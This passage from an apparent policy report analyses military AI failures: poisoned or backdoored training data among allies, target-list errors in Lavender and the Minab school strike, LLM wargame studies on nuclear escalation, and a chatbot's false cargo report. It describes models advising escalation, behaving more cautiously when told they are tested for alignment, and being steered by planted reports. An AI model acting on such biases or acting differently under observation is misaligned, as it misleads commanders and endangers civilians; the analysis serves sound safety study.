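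Suppose each of NATO's 32 members contributes data and each has an independent 5 percent chance of having an infiltrator who can add enough poisoned examples. The chance that at least one contribution is poisoned is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, but the risk grows with each added partner. Signed contributions would help investigators trace a poisoned document to its source and remove it from the next version. Each country could also keep its own fine-tuning data and permissions, so that a problem in one partner's additions would not spread to the others.

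Allies could instead use different models and compare the answers. This should expose a backdoor that exists in only one of them. Comparison works less well against falsehoods on the public web, since many models learn from the same pages. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 percent of the documents in one major open training collection and all of those in two others. Live search has a similar weakness. GDI found that Claude, an American model, and Mistral, a French one, repeated contested claims at almost the same rate. Two allied headquarters could ask different models about Volnoye and receive the same false report from the Russian defence ministry.

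## Errors in target data: Lavender in Gaza and the Minab school strike

A target database can be wrong even if no enemy has tampered with it. Analysts may apply a label too broadly, or fail to update a correct one when the facts change. The labels used for Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly scored people in Gaza for likely membership of an armed group, seem to have been too broad. In 2026, American missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A US database still listed the school as part of a naval base.

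### How Lavender reportedly worked

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender recommended people to target, while a related system, Gospel, recommended buildings.

By these accounts, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features those people shared, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Abraham's examples of such features include being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a possible target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names.

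The officers said the army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If the whole list was equally accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

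The Israeli military denies this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people approved for attack. The military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Later accounts of Israeli procedure describe a target room in which lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides, which conflicts with the reported 20-second check.

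Outsiders can't settle the dispute because, as Nadibaidze and colleagues note, it is hard to identify a system's precise role in a particular attack without privileged access. The two sides may also be describing different procedures, since an army can review a planned strike on a building at length and a strike on a junior fighter in seconds. Calling Lavender a database also doesn't rule out that it contains a column of scores. Whether analysts had to find separate evidence against each person matters more. Critics often assume that analysts merely approved the machine's choices, although Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment that found no such deference.

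### Why rare targets produce many false flags

Lists of people are subject to the same problem as the search for missile launchers, where false alerts far outnumbered correct ones. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. A program flags 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 members and 19,400 non-members, so only 58 percent of its flags are correct.

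The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of members in the population. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of members the program flags and *f* the share of non-members it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 0.03. Non-members outnumber members by 32 to 1, so even a small *f* produces many wrong flags. The program still classifies 97.8 percent of the population correctly, and a developer could truthfully call it 98 percent accurate, but an officer needs to know how often a flagged person is a member.

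The 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. The program in the example could match that rate while flagging 27,000 members only if it wrongly flagged no more than 3,000 non-members, or 0.3 percent of them. As a rough check, if 90 percent of the reported 37,000 flags were right, the armed groups must have had at least 33,300 members. If they had only 30,000, at least 7,000 flags were wrong, or about 19 percent.

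Generating targets faster multiplies these errors. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. With a 10 percent error rate, the human process would yield ten wrong targets a year and the AI system five a day. Shereshevsky's concern, however, is that an army that no longer runs out of targets may destroy far more than before, even if every target is lawful.

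### Proxies, loose labels and a lower threshold

The arithmetic above would apply even if the errors fell on people at random, but Lavender's reported design would have concentrated them on particular kinds of people.

Nobody can directly observe membership of a secret organisation, so Lavender relied on proxies, measurable features that tend to accompany membership. A militant may change phones to avoid surveillance, but a family that has fled its home may also change phones and addresses. Because bombing makes many families flee, the proxy becomes less reliable as the war goes on, and its errors fall mostly on displaced people. This bias is systematic, so more phone records would not remove it.

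Loose labels affect what Lavender learns. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data counted some employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, such as civil defence workers, as Hamas operatives. A program trained on such data will flag people who resemble rescue workers. According to the officers, the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

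A loose label can also make an audit overstate accuracy. Suppose checkers review 1,000 flags and call 900 of them right. If 150 of those 900 are rescue workers whom the checkers count as members, the true error rate is 25 percent, not 10. The reported 90 percent accuracy therefore means little without the checkers' definition of a member.

The officers also described constant pressure for more targets, and said the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold. The next table extends the earlier example and assumes that members' and non-members' scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

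| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,600 (72%) | 2,910 (0.3%) | 88% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 19,400 (2%) | 58% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 48,500 (5%) | 37% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,500 members and 29,100 non-members, so only about one in 20 of the new names is a member. An accuracy figure measured at one threshold is therefore almost useless for judging names added later at a lower one.

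### A school in a military record

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children.

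The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was also painted on the asphalt, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The school had an online presence for years.

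At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to another Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one corrected the entry.

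The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name sites that forces must not attack. One outdated entry could therefore put the school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

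CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform also alerted commanders to records that needed rechecking, and that senior officers set the alerts aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026) summarises the report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had refreshed records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified.

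### Official findings and what they leave open

Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the panel concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The panel also judged the failure to update and verify the intelligence to be reckless, which is worse than negligent. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the strike was not a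 blameless mistake, since the law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. The US government rejects the UN report and has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The UN experts say the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Pentagon officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead said the building was chosen because of its old classification. Both accounts could be true if a report about a commander made an already listed building a more attractive target. The Pentagon's own report might settle the matter, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

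### The known role of AI at Minab

People had labeled the site of the Minab school as military years before the strike, and the error was already in the data that went into Maven, the targeting platform. There is no public account of a recognition model misclassifying an image of the school as a base.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site later entered Maven with other potential targets and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was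 at fault.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who trusted software to warn them, while CNN's describe commanders who received warnings and overrode them. The accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one the staff trusted, or reached different people. If CNN is right, software that flagged old records would not have been enough to prevent the strike.

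The Decoder goes further, stating that Claude, then Maven's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials who described the investigation did not say that Claude suggested the school, so the claim is weak evidence about this strike. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI played any part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The evidence best supports the conclusion that AI helped an existing error pass quickly through the targeting process, while some staff assumed that the software was checking for mistakes. Without Maven, the entry would still have been wrong, but people would have spent longer preparing the list and might have noticed the school. However, the staff who had reviewed the building by hand since 2019 never corrected its entry.

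Other checks had also been removed. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Their work, described in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), included mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site.

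### When yesterday's targets become training data

Errors like these can outlast a single strike if armed forces use the results of old operations to train new models. Suppose 5 percent of houses contain hidden weapons in both a northern and a southern district. Because of an old tip, soldiers search 600 houses in the north and 400 in the south, and find weapons in about 30 houses in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on the number of finds but not the number of searches will rate the north as 50 percent more dangerous.

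If the army divides the next 1,000 searches according to that rating, soldiers will again search 600 houses in the north and 400 in the south. They will find about 30 caches in the north and about 20 in the south, as before, and the new data will seem to confirm the model. If the army instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher rating, it will find no more caches in the south, which will then look safe.

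Strikes make the problem worse because the people they kill can't dispute their labels. If staff record everyone on a list like Lavender's as a confirmed member after an attack, each wrongly flagged person becomes another training example of a member. If many of these people were displaced civilians who had changed phones, the next model will give people like them even higher scores. No public evidence shows that Israel retrained Lavender this way.

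A similar loop can form around buildings without any machine learning. Each time staff reviewed the Minab site and left its entry unchanged, later readers had more reason to trust the label. An assessment after the strike can break the loop by recording what the missiles hit. According to CNN reporting in Egypt Independent, as of early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA to carry out the third and final phase of that assessment, which the agency almost always does. Without a correction, a strike on a school could enter the records as a successful strike on a naval facility.

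### Dated records and checks before a strike

Linking the databases would address the clearest failure at Minab, where the correct information existed but never reached the people who needed it. Each entry could also include any analyst's objection and the date someone last checked the entry against a recent image. The date matters because older entries are more likely to be wrong. If 1 percent of listed buildings change their use each year, about 10 of 1,000 records will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten.

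Keeping every record current takes a lot of staff time. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff spent more than a year updating critical information on several thousand targets in North Korea, even with extra satellite images. Warnings about a record's age are also less effective when most records are old. A better rule would apply only to the targets that commanders intend to strike. It would block approval until a named person had checked a recent image, because officers can set aside an alert more easily than a block.

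Such a rule would require little labour. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days for one person. Central Command's former team of ten could have finished in just over two days. This assumes that recent images are available, and harder cases would take longer. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about Minab. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 already shows the painted walls and play markings, so a reviewer with any later picture would have had a good chance of noticing the school.

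Re-checking helps less with a list of people, because a photograph cannot show whether someone belongs to an armed group, and checking the same phone data again would repeat the error. Analysts would need a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order or a witness, and finding it would take much longer than 20 seconds.

Software can help decide which buildings need a closer look. A program could compare each target with a public map and alert a person if the map shows a school or hospital. In June, the Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but this doesn't show how many they miss. Using public maps also reintroduces the risk of planted data, since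 an enemy could mark a headquarters as a school. A match should therefore trigger a human review rather than automatically remove the target.

### Separate error rates and random audits

An average error rate can hide where a system fails. The next table uses the middle threshold from the earlier example and splits the population into two districts. In one, many people have fled their homes and changed phones.

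| Where people live | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | False-flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with many displaced people | 5,400 of 6,000 | 12,000 of 200,000 | 6% | 31% |
| Everywhere else | 21,600 of 24,000 | 7,400 of 770,000 | 1% | 74% |
| Whole territory | 27,000 of 30,000 | 19,400 of 970,000 | 2% | 58% |

More than two thirds of flags in the first district are wrong, but a commander who knew only the overall figure would think most of them were right. With separate figures, the army could stop using the phone proxy there or demand more evidence. But it is hard to get enough cases with known answers from each place. A sample of 300 flags from the whole territory would include about 112 from the first district, while a smaller group might supply only a handful, so auditors would have to sample such groups more heavily.

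These figures come from random audits, which are good at revealing widespread faults. If 5 percent of 1,000 target records are wrong, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one error. But the sample has only a 10 percent chance of including any particular record, such as the one for the Minab school. An audit therefore can't replace a check before each strike. By Abraham's account, the Israeli army made roughly this substitution when it relied on the rest of Lavender's list because a sample had given favourable results.

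Auditors should also be independent of the team that wrote the labels, and should work from a narrow written definition of a member, so that they don't repeat the team's mistakes. To break the feedback loop, they need some cases that the model did not choose. In the example of the two districts, soldiers could search 100 randomly chosen houses in each. They would find about five caches in each district, and the supposed difference between north and south would disappear. However, some patrols would have to search houses the model rates as unpromising, and commanders short of soldiers may be unwilling to allow that during a war.

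## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

The error at Minab began in a database, but a language model that proposes plans could add its own errors. It might recommend force too readily or overstate the threat from some countries. A consistent bias of this kind would affect every plan the model drafted. Drinkall (2025) reports in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril is building Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that uses language models to draft operations plans and simulate courses of action. US commands in the Pacific and Europe are due to receive it first.

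Outsiders can't observe such advice in a real crisis, so researchers put models into simulated ones and count what they choose.

### The 2024 escalation games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed the game that several later studies adapted. In each run, one language model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every leader chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three opening situations, for 150 runs in total, and scored every action by its severity.

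| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average daily score per country rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2 percent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

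The scale exaggerates any tendency towards conflict. One nuclear strike cancels out 30 acts of de-escalation, and a model that chose equally often among the six types would average 17 points per action. A positive score can therefore come from erratic choices as well as from a preference for force.

### Target choices in 90 simulated air wars

Drinkall adapted the game to study which targets models choose. Six unnamed countries, all played by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 times, with ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and the opening scenario otherwise unchanged. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such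 as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

The legal measures count strikes per run. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall treats any strike on a target from the civilian list as crossing a red line. Strikes on dual-use targets fall in a grey zone, because their legality depends on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians.

To measure moral harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The measure is based on a US military practice that requires higher-level approval for a strike if planners expect more than a set number of civilian casualties.

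| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama crossed the red line in significantly more runs than either of the other models. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance.

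If every country used all its actions, a run would contain 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices. A program choosing at random from the available actions would make about 42 civilian strikes, compared with Llama's 3.5. All three models therefore strongly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for a planning tool. Drinkall acknowledges that the choice of actions may have encouraged aggression, since 15 of the 30 were kinds of strike.

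Expected casualties per strike rose during the war for all three models. Since each target's value is fixed, the models must have moved towards deadlier targets. This could be a fault in how models handle long conflicts, or a response to the attacks that had accumulated by then. Without human players in the same game, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Drinkall found little regional bias. The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, but it made some difference for dual-use sites. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini hit 1.8 times as many in the Middle East, and Llama hit about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. This was a weak test of national bias because the countries had no real names and ten runs per model and region are enough to detect only large differences.

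### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options described in words. Payne scored these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with 0 for returning to the starting position and 450 for the first use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons.

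Claude reached that level in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game simulated accidents by replacing its choice with a more severe one.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose one in about 650 choices, even when losing. Random picks would have produced roughly 170 concessions, so the mix of options can't explain this result, which is the clearest sign of a consistent tendency in any of these games. The instructions might explain some of it. The games had winners and losers, and some scenarios included warnings to a leader that it would lose allies if it backed down or that this opportunity might not return.

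GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike) in games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

Models look much less warlike when a simulation starts from peace. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt described each of five factors as high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. The average willingness was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to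 100. Together, the two studies suggest that models are reluctant both to start a war and to back down once a confrontation has begun.

### Advice that changes with the country

The most direct way to test for national bias is to change only the country that receives the advice in a crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* with 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

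The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

The same group's earlier benchmark produced a different country ranking. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven older models 400 scenarios, which became 66,473 questions once the researchers filled in the countries. These models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A country ranking from one test may therefore not hold in another, though the two benchmarks used different models and different kinds of force, so the results don't show that a bias reversed.

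Not every difference between a model's answers for different countries is bias, either. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so an adviser who knows this should treat them differently. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned that promise. The researchers decline to call the differences they found bias because they have no neutral standard for comparison.

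In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) had four models vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions, using the real votes as the standard. A model scored +1 for supporting a draft the country had opposed and −1 for the opposite mistake. Across this and four other tests, the models tended to portray the United States, Britain and France as more supportive than the standard, and China and Russia as more obstructive.

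Another test by Choi and colleagues is less convincing. They told the models that a resolution had failed because of a veto, although it had passed, and asked who was responsible. The answers concentrated on Russia, which is a sensible guess because Russia has used its veto more than any other member. The simulated votes are better evidence, though they concern how models portray countries rather than whether the models would advise attacking those countries.

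### What the experiments say about causes

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they subside. This is plausible but untested. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different collections of text.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese.

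Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with the suffering of survivors, but could not examine the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

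The evidence on instruction tuning, which here includes training to avoid harmful answers, comes mainly from Rivera and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with and without it. When the game began without a conflict, 7 percent of the untuned model's actions were nuclear, compared with none of the tuned model's. The untuned model once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." Tuning probably accounts for most of the gap, although the untuned model also received a shorter history of the game. Tuning does not remove the problem, since Payne's models were all tuned and still used nuclear weapons in most of their games.

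Experiments have isolated the effect of wording better than that of any other cause. Chupilkin repeated all the questions with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers to the original questions, but when the sentence was added, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers. This change occurred mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence, not because every model gave more weight to civilian deaths. A safety test that tells the model it is being tested may therefore measure behaviour that commanders will not see in use.

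Other wording has smaller effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear recommendations rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

They also tested the fixed answer options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or not. All 14 of those answers proposed cooperation with conditions. A fixed menu can therefore make a model seem less flexible than it would be in conversation. None of these studies varied the share of violent options while keeping the rest of the game the same, so how much that share affects the results is unknown.

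### From a text game to a headquarters

In the games run by Rivera, Drinkall and Payne, models gave orders as national leaders, whereas a staff assistant would offer options to an officer, who could reject them or ask for others. The games also left out allies who object, reports that arrive late and subordinates who refuse. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. This deliberately removed refusals, which might protect a real headquarters.

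The answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked once could receive either. Asking again would expose this random variation, but any consistent bias would remain in the answers.

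People escalate in wargames too, so a model's escalation is a concern only if it exceeds what competent officers would do with the same information. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but their study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) provides the most direct evidence, comparing models with expert players in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the actions directly.

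Later papers summarise this comparison differently. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive. The models tested are now more than two years old, and the game had no nuclear options. None of these studies has a human baseline for the 2026 models. The evidence is enough to show that an army should test its own system before using it for planning, but not that a model's advice would be more warlike than a human staff's.

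### How an opponent could use a known lean

None of these experiments let an opponent shape the reports a model reads, so the danger described here is inferred rather than demonstrated. If true statements pushed the model in a predictable direction, an opponent could use them to steer it without breaking into the system or planting instructions, as in prompt injection.

A country that wanted its rival to overreact and lose the support of its allies could announce a deadline for talks, knowing that the rival's planning model becomes more aggressive when time is short. If it wanted the rival to hesitate, it could fill public reports with estimates of civilian deaths. A third country could leave Russian-looking traces in a cyberattack, hoping that a model biased toward attributing attacks to Russia would not evaluate other suspects. Any of them could test different wordings in thousands of trials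 on the commercial version of the model, though the military version might respond differently because it would have other instructions and documents.

Payne's tournament comes closest to testing this. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint. The other models learned to predict this from its moves, escalated, and beat it in all four games. They did not plant reports, but the result shows that an opponent can exploit a bias towards restraint as well as one towards force. Exploiting it was also risky. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing away from its threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack.

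### Prompts, tuning and panels of models

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested simple remedies for escalation in Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran each version ten times with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. One remedy lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

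| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Lower temperature probably helps by removing rare, severe actions, which weigh heavily on this scale. If so, part of the model's apparent lean toward escalation was randomness. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

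Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging but too narrow to support that conclusion. They tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a leader who conceded every dispute would have scored very well. GPT-5.2's defeats show why an army would need to measure both escalation and success before instructing a model to favour de-escalation.

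Further tuning could also help, since the tuned GPT-4's choices were much less violent than the untuned version's. But none of these studies retrained a model to remove a bias and then checked its advice. Such retraining would also require someone to decide how much force is appropriate, and experts disagree about that.

Consulting several models can be a useful check, but it may miss tendencies the models share. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models, so a second model's advice will often differ from the first's and give the officer a reason to look closer. But seven of those eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All four of Choi and colleagues' models leaned against China and Russia, and one extra sentence moved all 20 of Chupilkin's models in the same direction.

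A majority vote can strengthen a bias the models share. Suppose three models each recommend a strike 20 percent of the time, independently of one another. A majority will recommend it about 10 percent of the time, so the vote makes the advice more cautious. But if a slanted briefing raises each model's rate to 70 percent, a majority will recommend a strike 78 percent of the time. The officer would then usually see two or three models recommend a strike, and might take their agreement as confirmation.

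Shared training text is a likely reason for these common leans, because many developers draw on the same public web archives and literature on war. Developers also use similar tuning methods. Buying models from different countries may not do much to avoid the shared leans. One of the four models that leaned against China was Qwen, which is Chinese. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options most often and ERNIE recommended them least, and all three are Chinese.

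A staff could learn more by giving one model the same report several times, with the country names exchanged or a deadline removed, than by asking a panel of similar models. This takes only a few extra queries and would reveal a bias that the panel might share. Someone who knows the countries would still have to judge whether each change in the advice reflects a real difference between them.

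## The false report on a Chinese cargo ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that had circulated across the military, claiming that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

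### What CNN's sources said

The false report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which closely follows CNN's text, an analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government files and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

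CNN's anonymous sources did not all confirm the same details. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and "another source", who may be a fifth person, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", the story's two best-known phrases.

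CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside the government can judge how bad the mistake was. If the chatbot mistook a vacuum pump for part of a uranium enrichment plant, the error would be understandable, since such plants use vacuum pumps. It would be much worse if the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest.

The AI tool the analyst used is also unknown. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so whether the analyst used an internal or a commercial tool may make little difference to accuracy, but it matters more for secrecy. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the analyst used GenAI.mil, but that platform handles only unclassified work. If the analyst used it, secret intelligence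 went into a system that should not have held any.

Most accounts say the chatbot combined the secret and public material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. An analyst who chose the documents could have listed them in the report, but if the chatbot searched government files by itself, the analyst may never have seen what it relied on.

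Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*.

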